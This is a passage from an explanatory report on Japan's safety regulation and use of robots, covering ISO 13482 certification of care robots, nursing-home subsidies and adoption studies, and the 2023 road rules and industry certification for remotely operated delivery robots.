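A maker can also have part of a robot certified. In 2019 JQA certified a Panasonic control system for small self-driving vehicles that carry people with reduced mobility through places like airports. Panasonic's *Safety Control Systems Designed for Robotic Mobility Obtains International Standard Certification* (2019) describes a system that prevents collisions, monitors speed and detects faulty sensors. The system met IEC 62061, an alternative to ISO 13849-1 that grades control functions on a different scale. A maker may be able to save some work by reusing such a system in another product. But the certificate provides little evidence about whether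 the next vehicle will tip over, because that depends on its wheels and weight.

The Japan Automobile Research Institute, which had begun evaluating personal care robots in 2009, later took over the Tsukuba centre. It suited the work because car testers routinely use crash dummies, braking tests and vibration rigs. The change also eased a conflict of interest, because a single public institute had until then developed the methods, advised the makers and run the tests, although JQA issued the certificates.

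### A standard without numbers

Engineers who took a combined care bed and wheelchair through certification complained in 2015 that ISO 13482 was conceptual and lacked concrete values. They also found the functional safety standards behind it hard to interpret. They thought a maker could therefore read the standard and still not know how to design or evaluate a robot that would pass.

The maker of a bed-to-wheelchair machine would want to know how hard a padded arm may press on a resident's ribs. ISO acknowledges in its summary of ISO 13482 that no exhaustive and internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from an impact existed when it published the standard. In the standard's introduction, it leaves fuller figures for children, older people and pregnant women to future editions.

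The two technical reports were ISO's main response. The 2019 guidelines work through five sample robots: a high-risk mobile servant, a low-risk mobile servant, a person carrier, and two physical assistants, only one of them strapped to the user. Each example goes from the list of hazards to the required performance level, so an engineer can see a finished assessment. The 2020 report provides the test methods, many with pass criteria, and describes artificial skin and underlying tissue that a laboratory can use in place of a person's.

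This helped more with the method than with the missing values. ISO warns that makers cannot apply the examples' results to other robots, because even identical robots pose different risks in different surroundings or with different users. Both documents are guidance, so makers may depart from them.

A conceptual standard is defensible because in 2014 nobody knew which care robots would sell, and a limit written for a powered suit could have been useless or harmful for a robot that helps people to the toilet. A bad number in a standard is also hard to remove, since makers design products around it. But the approach favours firms that can afford safety engineers and several rounds of discussion with a certifier.

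### Frightened, frail or ill

ISO 13482 covers mental harm but has no test for it, so critics who say the standard neglects such harm are only partly right. The first edition has a clause on hazards due to stress, posture and usage, and another on people who fail to notice a robot. The draft of the second edition gives mental stress its own heading. A maker who ignored a resident's fear of being lifted would not be following the standard. A laboratory can measure the force on a dummy's ribs, but the 2020 report has no equivalent method for fear.

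Other concerns are harder for a machinery standard to address. Someone with dementia may believe that the robot cares about them, or a home may buy robots in order to employ fewer people. The consumer brochure on the standard from BSI, the British standards body, states that it does not cover ethical issues and that further standards were planned. Treating ethics separately is defensible, provided nobody takes a safety certificate as a judgement on the care. But safety and ethics overlap in practice. Sárosi's review found that users' trust and their own sense of safety also affect how safe a robot is. A resident who panics and grabs the bed rail, for example, can make a normal lift dangerous.

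Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, builds on this with a more general objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Lee argues that safety depends on how the robot and the person interact and is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which in turn changes what the robot perceives and does next. Lee accepts that the standard recognises such hazards, but finds no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for them. A designer can limit a factory robot's task, workspace and co-workers, but children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home, and a home robot must be safe around them to be of much use.

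The point about tests is largely correct. The 2020 report has a chapter on the reliability of autonomous decisions, but its only specific test is whether the robot identifies objects correctly. The lack of enforcement is a weaker criticism, since ISO has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Its standards gain force when a law, a contract or a subsidy scheme refers to them.

Lee also asks whose behaviour counts as normal ("Whose gait sets the baseline?") and notes that older people, often the main intended users, have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard. The usual reply is that ISO 13482 applies to people of any age and that the maker must assess the risk for the robot's actual users. But individual makers have no better injury data than ISO has. Having more older people on the committee would help it notice problems it had overlooked, such as a stop button too stiff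 for arthritic fingers. They could not supply the missing limits, though, and it is hard to see who could, since no ethics committee would approve pressing a plate against frail ninety-year-olds to measure when it becomes painful.

It can also be hard to tell whether a care robot is a medical device. ISO's guidelines list a "self-transfer robot" that moves a patient between bed and wheelchair as a medical robot. But a powered suit that helps a medical worker lift the patient into the wheelchair is a physical assistant robot, and outside medical law. If a robot could belong to more than one type, the guidelines let the maker choose its type and intended use. They note that settling on one type is usually in the maker's interest, because it avoids contradictory requirements. If a robot really has two jobs, such as serving lunch and dispensing medicines, the maker should consider both sets of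 standards.

The extra evidence that medical law demands is about treatment, and a machine that only lifts people is not sold as a treatment, although a resident could fairly object that a fall hurts just as much in either category. HAL fits this division, since Cyberdyne sells medical and non-medical versions. The division works less well in a nursing home, where nearly every resident has some illness or disability and the difference between a resident and a patient may depend only on how the robot is marketed.

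### The second edition

ISO has been revising the standard for several years. Its national members voted on a draft of the second edition between August and November 2024, and ISO registered a final draft in July 2025. In June 2026 the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained in force. The details below come from the 2024 draft, and the final text may differ.

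ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) expands the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, whether they are stationary, mobile or worn on the body. A hotel's delivery robot would come under the same standard as a household helper. Wearable robots get a separate chapter, which covers hazards such as those from putting the suit on, disinfecting it, and bending a joint beyond its range. The document also adds clauses on cybersecurity and data protection, on robots that ride in lifts, and on moving a robot out of the way in an emergency.

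The draft is stricter about functional safety than the first edition, which recommends performance levels that the maker's own risk assessment can override. The draft moves the performance requirements for safety functions into an annex that is binding on any maker who claims to conform. It explains how to judge the severity of an injury, its probability and the chance of avoiding it, and another annex gives a worked example. This partly addresses the engineers' 2015 complaint, at least for control systems. Makers of home humanoids will face the new text just as they try to move from prototypes to products.

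The most surprising change for Japan is that ISO has deleted the clauses on person carrier robots from the draft and now states in the scope that the document has no requirements for transporting people. On a plain reading, the draft does not cover a machine that lifts a resident out of bed and rolls two metres to a wheelchair, or Panasonic's airport vehicles. Resyone, one of the first certified products, would be a doubtful case because half of it is a wheelchair.

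No other standard will fill the gap soon. ISO's planned common safety standard for service and industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, reached the working-draft stage in April 2026, but its scope excludes transporting and lifting people. Makers can turn to the existing standards for patient hoists and electric wheelchairs, but those assume that a person is in control, whereas ISO 13482 was written to address the risks of machines that act by themselves.

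The draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic either. A delivery robot that fully conformed to it would still need another authority's permission to cross the street. Cleaning robots, lawn mowers and driverless industrial trucks are also outside the scope, but they have their own standards.

### Duties for the operator

ISO 13482 sets requirements for makers and suppliers. Some risk always remains after they have done their work, and in a nursing home the staff have to manage it. Japan issued a standard for operators, JIS Y 1001, in July 2019. ISO published its own, ISO 31101, in 2023, and in March 2026 Japan revised JIS Y 1001 to match the ISO standard without technical changes.

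The introduction to JIS Y 1001 gives two reasons for the standard. The first is that careful design cannot make a robot safe without careful operation. The second is that some organisations had learned from experience how to run robots safely, but nobody had organised their methods into a system that a newcomer could follow.

The standard does not regulate the robot. It requires the operator to have a *safety management system*, which means a repeated cycle of planning, carrying out the plan, checking the results and correcting what went wrong. In a nursing home with the bed-to-wheelchair machine, that would involve work of this kind:

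- The manager names someone with responsibility and authority for safety.
- Before the machine arrives, staff assess the risks in their own building, such as a narrow room or a sloping threshold.
- Care workers learn to use the machine, and the home keeps a record of who is competent.
- Residents learn what the machine will do to them, and the home considers visitors and others who never agreed to be near it.
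- Staff practise what to do if the machine stops with somebody in its arms.
- The home records dangerous events, audits itself and changes its procedures when necessary.

An annex covers how the operator's plans relate to the limits that the maker set, since the maker's calculations depend on those limits. The stop function needed only level d because a care worker stood beside the machine with a finger on the button. If the home is short of staff at night and someone tapes the button down, the harm is no longer avoidable, the function ought to meet level e, and the certificate doesn't describe how the home is using the machine.

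JIS Y 1001 therefore emphasises two-way communication. The maker should supply suitable information, and the operator should ask about anything unclear and report what it learns about safety in use. These reports could give makers some of the evidence that laboratories can't, such as how often the stop function operates and how residents react when it does. Reporting may also be the easiest duty to neglect, because writing up an incident takes a care worker's time and could embarrass the home, and the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

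## How care robots fared in Japanese nursing homes

By 2015 a Japanese nursing home could buy a care robot with a safety certificate, and the government was eager for homes to do so. Homes could not find enough staff. The work is hard on the back, and in 2017 it paid an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The health ministry now expects the country to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022.

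### Targets and the priority list

The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, in its *New Robot Strategy* (2015), set these targets for 2020:

- Raise the share of people who would like to use robots when giving care from 59.8% to 80%.
- Raise the share who would like robots to help when they receive care from 65.1% to 80%.
- Cut to zero the risk that care workers hurt their backs, by using robots to move residents.
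- Reach domestic sales of 50 billion yen. (The English translation assigns this target to surgical robots, but a footnote derives it from demand for nursing, so the headquarters almost certainly meant care robots.)

Three of these targets measure opinions or sales. Only the back-pain target measures whether the robots help, but it leaves out the residents.

The headquarters was more realistic about prices. It thought engineers might one day build a humanoid that could carry a person in its arms, but that nursing homes could never afford one. It asked instead for cheap devices with only the functions they needed.

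In 2012 the health and economy ministries drew up a list of priority fields, which they used to steer developers towards such devices. In 2015 the list covered lifting, mobility, toileting, bathing and monitoring. Nursing homes can get a public subsidy to buy a robot only if it belongs to a field on the list and lightens the work of care staff.

The ministries last revised the list in June 2024. According to their announcement, they added rehabilitation exercises, meals and nutrition, and dementia support, which brought the total to nine fields and 16 types of device. They also changed the name from "robot technology" to "care technology". In an explanatory note, they wrote that the list should reflect what care sites need rather than start from the technology.

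The new name is accurate, since the list now includes care-record software. But it makes the government's adoption targets easier to meet, because a home can count towards them without owning a robot that moves. Health ministry slides from June 2026 give the targets as 50% of care providers using digital technology or care robots in 2026, and 90% in 2029.

### Subsidies and insurance payments

Prefectures began to subsidise purchases of care robots in 2015, with central government money. In 2017 they typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen. The limits are now much higher, at 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing device and 300,000 yen for most others. Homes that meet certain conditions get at least three quarters of the cost. A separate 22-billion-yen programme concentrates on monitoring devices, record software and staff headsets. The ministry considers the time savings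 from these confirmed, but does not include lifting robots in that group.

A subsidy helps a home buy a device but gives the home no reason to keep using it. Homes also can't charge residents more for care with a robot, because the government fixes prices under Japan's long-term care insurance. In fiscal 2024 the ministry therefore added a payment for homes that use technology to improve how they work. The lower rate is 10 units a month for each resident, or about 100 yen, and requires at least one monitoring device, headset system or record-keeping program. The higher rate is 100 units and requires a home to use all three, divide tasks sensibly among its staff and show that the changes have worked.

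At both rates, the home must have a committee on residents' safety, quality of care and staff workload. It must also send the ministry yearly data on residents' quality of life and on staff hours and leave. Homes on the higher rate must also measure psychological strain and study how staff spend their time. A maker can get a robot certified without any of this information.

By August 2025, 22.1% of eligible providers claimed the lower rate and only 2.7% the higher one. Most of those on the lower rate said they didn't claim the higher one because it was difficult to equip every resident with a monitoring device. For a home with 80 residents, the higher rate brings in about 80,000 yen a month. At the average price of 254,000 yen, 80 devices cost about 20 million yen. Without a subsidy, it would take 21 years of payments to cover that cost.

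The ministry also relaxed a staffing rule for one category of care home. Homes that use several monitoring and communication technologies may apply to employ 0.9 care workers or nurses for every three residents instead of one. They must first run a trial of at least three months at normal staffing, and front-line staff must help judge the results. The change has had little effect so far, and eight homes reported data under it for fiscal 2024. Homes of this type already employ an average of one worker for every 2.6 residents, so the old minimum was not what kept most of them from cutting staff.

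### What homes bought

The most recent official figures come from a health ministry survey from September to November 2025. The first column of figures covers 2,565 providers of residential or overnight care. The other two cover, for each device, every respondent that owns it.

| Device | Providers that have it | Owners no longer using it | Average price per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 47.2% | 1.8% | 254,000 yen |
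| Bathing | 26.2% | 2.7% | 3,318,000 yen |
| Lifting and transfer | 15.8% | 18.7% | 570,000 yen |
| Mobility | 4.4% | 11.8% | 518,000 yen |
| Communication | 2.9% | 18.8% | 394,000 yen |
| Toileting | 2.2% | 12.8% | 418,000 yen |

Monitoring devices detect when a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help. Their use has spread quickly, from 30.0% in fiscal 2022. Communication robots have hardly spread. A 2017 survey with a somewhat different sample found them in 2.8% of nursing homes.

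Ten years after the strategy, fewer than one provider in six had a lifting device, so robots cannot have brought the risk of back injury close to zero. Owners were about ten times as likely to have stopped using lifting devices as monitoring devices, though about four in five owners of lifting devices still used them.

The survey probably makes the robots look slightly better than they were. Only 35.1% of the providers responded, and those with something to report may have been more likely to respond. A home that borrowed a robot, disliked it and returned it may not have been counted as an owner.

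### More people on the payroll

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on staffing. It covers 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017, 26% of which had at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, in 14.9% of homes, followed by lifting robots in 7.7%.

A simple comparison of homes with and without robots would be misleading. Larger homes and those with a personnel manager were more likely to buy robots, and these homes may also be better at hiring. Other homes might buy robots because they cannot find staff, which would make robots look worse than they are.

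The economists dealt with this by using differences between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, others planned to subsidise none, and the average was 0.21. A home in a generous prefecture was more likely to have a robot, for reasons unrelated to its own management. If the subsidy plans affected staffing only through the robots, any staffing differences linked to the plans must come from the robots. The economists checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets and accounted for other subsidies for recruiting workers.

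By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28%, nurses by 39% and all employees by about 26%. The increase came entirely from non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and often work part time. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12. The estimates for regular staff were negative but too uncertain to count as a fall. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem, although the drop in turnover was not statistically significant.

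Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) presents these results as evidence that robots help with the shortage. Whether they do depends on hours worked, which the survey did not record. Robots had no significant effect on the homes' revenue, and a home could hardly pay a quarter more people from the same income unless many of them worked short hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total working time may not have changed. Replacing one full-timer with two part-timers could still help a home that can't find full-timers, but it would not increase the amount of care.

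The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8% more staff. The economists suggest that this understates the benefit because the homes that bought robots were short of staff. That is plausible, but it means the larger figures depend on the assumption about subsidies.

The data are old, although Eggleston and colleagues published the final version only in August 2026. They argue that the early period is the most useful for countries where few homes have robots yet. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) followed homes in later years, between 2020 and 2022. Robots were again associated with higher employment and better retention, most strongly for monitoring robots and non-regular care workers.

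This second study also found that homes with robots restrained residents less often and that fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers, the sores people get from lying in one position. Lee and colleagues found that care workers shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch. These are correlations, and a well-run home might both buy robots and turn its residents regularly. But it is encouraging that the quality measures did not get worse.

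### Three robots in one home

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion after studying a single home. In *Relatives and Robots*, an Anthropology and Gerontology interview, Wright describes spending seven months there to see how staff worked before, during and after the robots' use. Wright published the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home needed help, since 86% of its staff complained of back pain and they had to lift some residents eight times a day.

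The first robot, Hug, was a lifting machine on wheels. A resident leaned into its padded front, and it raised them from the bed so that a care worker could move them to a wheelchair. Staff stopped using it within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and it could lift only a few residents comfortably.

Paro, a furry robot seal that responds to touch and sound, did better. Staff and residents liked it at first. But care workers had to watch the seal as well as the residents, because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another became so attached to it that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

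The third robot was Pepper, a child-sized humanoid that led exercise sessions. Residents tended not to follow it unless a care worker stood beside it, copying the movements and repeating the instructions. It had only a few routines, so people grew bored and the staff used it less.

The home's director concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough labour. *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, in Asian Robotics Review, quotes Wright's observation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them repeatedly to residents, supervise their use and put them away afterwards. Pepper also took over leading the exercises, which had been one of the more enjoyable parts of the job, while staff still had to do the lifting.

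A study of one home can't show how often robots end up in a cupboard. Wright's method is better at explaining why they do, which a questionnaire to managers would probably miss.

### Why the sensors stayed in use

The economists and the anthropologist can both be right because they were mostly looking at different machines. More than half of the homes with robots in the 2017 sample had monitoring robots, but none of the three robots Wright studied was a monitoring robot. The subsidy probably widened the difference, since a payment of up to 100,000 yen covers much of the price of a bed sensor but little of the price of a lifting robot. The economists' method measures staffing only in the homes that bought robots because of the subsidy, and those homes probably bought mainly sensors.

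With a bedside sensor, a night worker can leave a sleeping resident alone and go to someone who is trying to get up. In the 2025 survey, 40.4% of homes that used monitoring devices had replaced fixed night rounds with visits based on each resident's condition, and 35.8% had made the rounds less frequent. Only 3.3% had cut the number of night staff, which fits the economists' finding that robots did not displace workers.

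In the 2025 survey, 84% of owners thought that lifting devices had reduced the strain on staff, yet nearly one in five no longer used them, perhaps because using them takes time that staff need for other residents. Staff have to fetch a lifting robot, position it and put it back. If that adds three minutes to each lift, a resident who needs eight lifts a day needs an extra 24 minutes of staff time. The benefit is a healthier back, which a care worker may notice only years later.

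Lifting devices can save time where a lift would otherwise take two people. In a health ministry example, one worker with a device replaced two without, which cut the work of moving a resident by nine minutes per trip to the toilet. A home where workers usually lift alone would not save time this way. A manager cannot tell from the certificate or the price which case applies.

Bathing devices support this explanation. They are by far the most expensive, but they stay in the bathroom, where the staff need them every day, and few owners have given them up. (A home that has spent over 3 million yen on a bath also has other reasons to persevere.)

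Monitoring devices have also disappointed at some homes. At 38 homes, they cut the time each night worker spent on direct care and rounds by an average of 17 minutes. But in a larger set of time studies at 152 facilities between fiscal 2020 and 2024, the health ministry (MHLW) found that after devices were added, the time did not fall at 30.3% of facilities and fell by more than 30% at 17.1%. The time saved probably depends largely on whether a home changes its rounds, and a quarter of the homes in the 2025 survey had not.

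Communication robots are harder to judge by the minutes of staff time they save. Two thirds of their owners thought the robots had improved care, but far fewer thought they had eased the burden on staff. A resident who enjoys stroking Paro benefits even if a care worker has to keep watch. But Japanese policy intended the robots to make up for missing workers, and any supervision takes up staff time they were meant to save.

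*Robots vs migrants?* (Wright, 2019) also draws on the same fieldwork to question the idea that Japan must choose between robots and foreign workers. The 2017 data don't support that idea either. Homes with robots were more likely to employ immigrants, but the economists found no sign that the robots were the cause.

### What a safety certificate leaves out

ISO 13482 had least to do with bed sensors, the device that homes adopted most, because they neither move about nor support anyone. It was most relevant to the kind of machine that staff left in the corridor. That focus is reasonable, since a lifting robot, unlike a sensor, can break someone's hip. But because the standard had so little to do with the most widely adopted device, the growth in adoption is poor evidence for the value of certification.

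Safety was also a minor concern for providers that had bought no device. In the 2025 survey, 67.9% of them objected to the purchase price, 32.1% found it hard to choose a suitable device, and 24.2% wanted more data on whether the devices worked. Only 15.6% worried about the safety of residents or staff. Certification may have helped keep worry about safety low, but it could not address the other objections.

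A robot can also change what a resident does, with effects that a test on a dummy cannot detect. In a research brief, Lee and colleagues report that homes with mobility robots had more falls. This could happen even if the robots worked properly, because residents who get up and walk more often have more chances to fall. A resident may consider the independence worth that risk. To find out whether it is worth the risk, the home has to monitor how the resident fares as well as inspect the robot.

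The 2015 strategy anticipated part of this. Besides safety standards, it called for ethical standards for trials and for performance standards to establish that homes could use the equipment. The later insurance payment goes further by requiring homes to report on residents' quality of life and staff workloads. Those reports come from homes that have already bought the technology and want to keep the payment, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

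The ministry is running new trials in fiscal 2026. One set covers lifting, bathing and rehabilitation devices, and another covers AI in day care and home visits. The plans include comparing staff tasks, rest and anxiety, as well as residents' abilities, thinking and motivation, before and after the technology arrives. Analysis is due in January 2027, and the ministry intends to use the results when it next revises insurance payments.

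Most AI in Japanese care so far is software that summarises records or flags worrying vital signs. For AI-driven robots, the ministry's plan from April 2026 starts with serving meals, cleaning rooms and recording care data, where the ministry expects progress by about 2030. The plan leaves lifting, toileting and bathing for the medium to long term, because a robot would have to handle very different bodies safely and respect the resident's dignity. It also lists unsettled questions, including who is responsible when a robot injures a resident and which safety standards apply. The ministry also sees the cost to homes as an obstacle, as the headquarters did in 2015.

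## Japan's 2023 rules for delivery robots on pavements

Japanese nursing homes need no police permission to use lifting robots, but delivery robots could operate on public streets only as experiments until an amendment to the Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023. Parliament had passed the amendment a year earlier. The amendment's term for the robots it covers is *remotely operated small vehicles* (遠隔操作型小型車).

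The police based the change on street trials, some of them in the special zones. In a March 2023 circular, the Kagoshima police explain that robots in these trials could travel as pedestrians do if firms took certain precautions, so a general ban was unnecessary. But nobody in charge accompanies such a robot, so the police need to know beforehand whom to contact.

### What the law allows

The limits match those for electric wheelchairs, according to the economy ministry's summary of the amendment:

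- The robot may be at most 120 centimetres long, 70 wide and 120 high, not counting sensors on top.
- It must run on an electric motor and be unable to exceed 6 km/h. A robot capable of 9 km/h falls outside the category even when it travels at 6.
- It must have no sharp parts that could injure a pedestrian.
- It needs an emergency stop button in a contrasting colour, within easy reach from the front and the back, that stops the motor at once.

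The button is there partly so that a police officer can stop a robot that has lost its connection.

The robot must also have a remote human operator. The Kagoshima circular treats an operator as remote if they are more than roughly one or two metres away, too far to stop the robot immediately by hand. Anyone closer counts as a pedestrian, like someone pushing a cart. The remote operator must be able to drive the robot forwards and backwards, steer it, and change its speed. A stop button alone is not enough, and a robot that drives by program does not qualify if a human cannot take over.

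The law requires someone who can take control, but in practice the robots do most of the driving. They are allowed to brake or swerve by themselves to avoid a collision, and in current services one person watches up to four robots, more than anyone could steer at once.

The robot follows the traffic rules for pedestrians. It uses the pavement or the marked strip at the roadside, and keeps to the right-hand edge of a road that has neither. It obeys pedestrian signals and must give way to people on foot.

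### Notification instead of a licence

A firm that wants to run delivery robots on pavements notifies the public safety commission, the civilian board that oversees the police in each prefecture. The firm reports who it is, where the robots will run, where the remote operators sit, where the stop button is, and the robot's type and specifications. It attaches a map and evidence of how the robot is built and how it performs. The Osaka police ask for these papers at least a week before the robots start.

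Tokyo police check the paperwork, have the firm correct any errors, and then accept the notification. A Tokyo police leaflet shows that the robot must display its notification number and an official sign, so a pedestrian with a complaint can identify it.

These officials mainly check that the file is complete. Unlike a licensing authority, they do not have to decide whether the robot is safe enough, so the attached evidence matters a great deal.

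The police have more power once the robot is running. Officers can stop it or move it out of the way to prevent danger, and they can instruct the remote operator. For example, if a robot crosses a road diagonally, Osaka's standard instruction is for the operator to take it straight across. If the firm breaks the law, the commission can instruct the firm itself, including to keep its robots off the road until it has fixed the problem. Under Fukui Prefecture's rules, officers instruct the remote operator orally and the firm in writing. The ministry's summary mentions no power to inspect robots or control rooms, and the powers it does list are mostly useful after someone has noticed a problem.

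### Rakuten's route to a regular service

The online retailer Rakuten runs one of the best-documented services, in Harumi, a district of apartment towers on Tokyo Bay. Before the amendment, a firm like Rakuten needed the same two permissions for a street trial as the Segway organisers in Tsukuba. The police had a shorter permit procedure for small, slow robots that had already run for at least 240 hours, but these permits also covered only trials.

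The amendment took robots in the new category out of vehicle law, which had treated them as mopeds, and replaced the police permit with notification. An industry body now reviews a firm's robot and control system. The firm attaches the certificate to its notification and can then start a service with no end date. The economy ministry's progress report of March 2025 cites Rakuten's service in Harumi, which started on 6 November 2024, as an example of the move from trials to regular service.

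By the end of February 2026, Rakuten had ten robots running from 10 am to 9 pm every day, according to the minutes of a government and industry council that met in May 2026. They carried goods from 26 shops and restaurants to 188 delivery points for a fee of 100 yen. Rakuten had also changed its software so that a robot on its way back could take the next order. It reported steady growth in monthly deliveries, but the minutes do not give the number.

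In March 2026, Rakuten wanted to test how a top speed of 8 km/h would affect its delivery service. At that speed, the robot no longer qualified under the 2023 rules, so the company had to go back to experimental permits.

### Industry writes the checks

The government planned from the beginning for industry to write the detailed safety requirements. In its June 2021 growth plan, it promised a bill on the premise that industry would work on its own standards and certification, according to the Robot Delivery Association's founding presentation. The association was founded in January 2022. By that November it had 20 full members, including Honda, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Panasonic, Rakuten, Japan Post and an insurer (ロボットデリバリー協会, 2022). JQA, the body that certified the first care robots, was a supporting member.

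The drafters started from requirements that firms already had to meet in trials. An outline of the standard combines the safety rules for mopeds with the police criteria for automated driving experiments, and adds requirements for remote monitoring. The result covers the robot, the control station and the two working together. According to ロボットデリバリー協会's *遠隔操作型小型車 RDA安全基準等策定状況* (2023), a firm must carry out a risk assessment and then do the following:

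- State the weather and road conditions in which the robot cannot run.
- Declare how many robots one person will supervise, and explain why the system can handle that number.
- Meet a defined level of reliability for the functions that prevent collisions.
- State how much delay in communication the system can tolerate. (At 6 km/h, a robot travels about 80 centimetres in half a second.)

The certificate applies to a specific combination of robot type and control system. The association's review guide requires a new review if the firm changes either, and an additional one if it uses the same equipment in different surroundings or in a different way. For example, a robot approved for a quiet business park would need an additional review before it went to a shopping street.

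The ordinance accepts other documents that show the robot's structure and performance instead of the association's certificate, and the police run a separate scheme for approving types of robot. A small maker that distrusts its competitors in the association can therefore take another legal route, though the association presents its certificate as the normal one.

It makes sense to let industry do this work because the association's members know how their robots fail and can revise a standard without waiting for the government to amend an ordinance. The first certificates also came within months of the law taking effect. But the association exists to spread robot delivery, and it reviews its members' products against rules that those members wrote. Korea, by contrast, made certification a condition of using the pavement. Nothing in the published record suggests that Japan's arrangement has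 produced lax reviews, but an outsider would find it hard to tell.

Accident reporting is the weakest part. In May 2026, the association was still preparing a scheme to collect accident reports on robots it had certified. Firms would report within 24 hours, and the association would revise its standard if necessary. It also wants to collect reports of near misses. The scheme would have been most useful in the first three years, when everyone had the most to learn.

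### The figures after three years

The association had certified robots from four firms by February 2025 and from nine by May 2026. Some of these firms run several robots, while others may currently run none. The economy ministry's May 2026 report describes services spreading across the country but gives no national total for notifications or robots in service.

These reports do not give an accident total either. The association told the council that it expected accidents as use grew, which suggests that there had been few serious ones. But nobody has published the distance the robots travelled or the number of collisions, so there is no clean record like the one Tsukuba could show for its Segways.

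Under notification, one remote operator can currently supervise up to four robots. Firms tried ten at once in 2024 and 2025. When the operator takes control of one robot, the others stop. The association is studying whether they could keep moving and whether the operator has to watch the screens all the time. Ending constant monitoring would greatly change how people supervise the robots, but it might not require an amendment, because the legal definition depends on whether a person *can* take control.

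### Faster and larger robots

In March 2026 the cabinet adopted a logistics policy that calls for more trials of faster and larger robots, and for work on their safety and on rules for where they may drive. Three firms had already run trials with subsidies from the economy ministry.

Toyota tested a robot that pulled a trailer with up to 200 kilograms of goods at no more than 8 km/h. It ran the trial in a farming district of Okayama Prefecture, on a residential road closed to other traffic. A safety scanner raised false alarms where the slope changed suddenly. On the same route, the shopping basket in a smaller robot slid about and got stuck. Toyota had allowed for slopes and steps in the laboratory, but they were worse on the real road.

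In a trial in Fujisawa, south-west of Tokyo, Panasonic's robot drove at up to 9 km/h on the carriageway and switched to a slower mode on the pavement. Its wheels were 53 centimetres apart, three more than traffic law allows for mopeds, so it counted as an ordinary car under that law but as a moped under vehicle law. Panasonic's account of the trial lists the exemptions it needed, including from the requirements for a horn, mirrors and a second brake. The company began consulting the authorities in October 2025 and delivered goods on two days at the end of January. Staff along the route carried wireless stop buttons but never had to press them.

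Rakuten's faster robot stayed on the pavement in Harumi and served six customers over two days in March. It counted as a car but was too small for the machine that tests car brakes, so Rakuten compared measured stopping distances with calculated ones instead.

The consultancy PwC, which studied public acceptance for the ministry, reported one proposal for ending this confusion. It would put small, faster robots in the moped or electric scooter class and larger ones in the class for very small cars, with changes to suit automated driving. The robots could then lawfully use the carriageway, but they would need vehicle safety standards and clear rules on the remote operator's duties. PwC expects trials to continue through fiscal 2027, followed by detailed work on wider use. The city of Uda in Nara Prefecture aims to trial a larger robot on roads in fiscal 2028.

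PwC also asked people with disabilities what they needed. Blind people's representatives wanted the robot to announce by sound that it was approaching or stopping, and deaf people's representatives wanted flashing lights. Residents in Fujisawa similarly complained that they couldn't tell what the robot was about to do. These problems matter more at higher speeds, when people have less time to guess what the robot will do.

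### Does the speed limit cost too much?

Critics of the 6 km/h limit argue that it keeps the robots safe by making them nearly useless, and Panasonic's estimates support them. The table lists those estimates alongside the energy a robot carries into a collision, which is half its mass times its speed squared. The first row assumes 100 kilograms, the approximate weight of Panasonic's robot for notified services, and the others assume 200, the loaded weight of its trial robot.

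| Top speed | Main surface | Food delivery radius | Parcels per robot in 12 hours | Energy in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | Pavement | 1 km | 11 | 140 joules |
| 9 km/h | Carriageway | 2 km | 20 | 625 joules |
| 20 km/h | Carriageway | 3–4 km | 38 | 3,100 joules |

If four robots each made 11 deliveries in 12 hours at Rakuten's fee of 100 yen, customers would pay 4,400 yen in total, or under 370 yen an hour. That would have to cover the remote operator's wages, before the cost of the robots. A fee of around 300 yen, which about 70% of people in PwC's survey would consider paying, would bring in about 1,100 yen an hour. Payments from shops would help, and the ministry has suggested that robots also carry advertising or patrol parks.

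The low speed limit makes such light oversight acceptable. At 140 joules, the robot carries about twice the kinetic energy of a 70-kilogram adult walking at 5 km/h, and half that of the same person jogging at 10 km/h. A collision could still knock over a frail person, but the likely harm is small enough that letting a firm start on a week's notice is reasonable. At 20 km/h, the heavier robot carries about 22 times as much energy, and checking only that a firm's file is complete would no longer be enough.

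The trials also suggest that the speed limit slows deliveries less than critics claim. Panasonic's faster robot halved the delivery time on a 500-metre route, but still took 8 minutes 34 seconds, an average of 3.5 km/h. Some of that time may have been spent on loading and handover. Panasonic says steps and overgrown hedges slow robots on pavements, so part of the gain probably came from leaving the pavement. In Harumi, where the robot stayed on the pavement, raising the top speed by a third cut the average delivery time by only about 15%.

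Supervision costs may matter as much as speed. Going from four robots per remote operator to ten would multiply deliveries per operator by 2.5, a larger gain than Panasonic expects from a speed of 9 km/h. The higher ratio would not change the energy of each collision, though a distracted operator might allow more collisions. In the Okayama district, Toyota's partners estimated delivery sales of about a million yen a month and found that the profit would not cover the robots' fixed costs. Neither faster robots nor more robots per operator would bring many more customers to a district with about 1,000 households.

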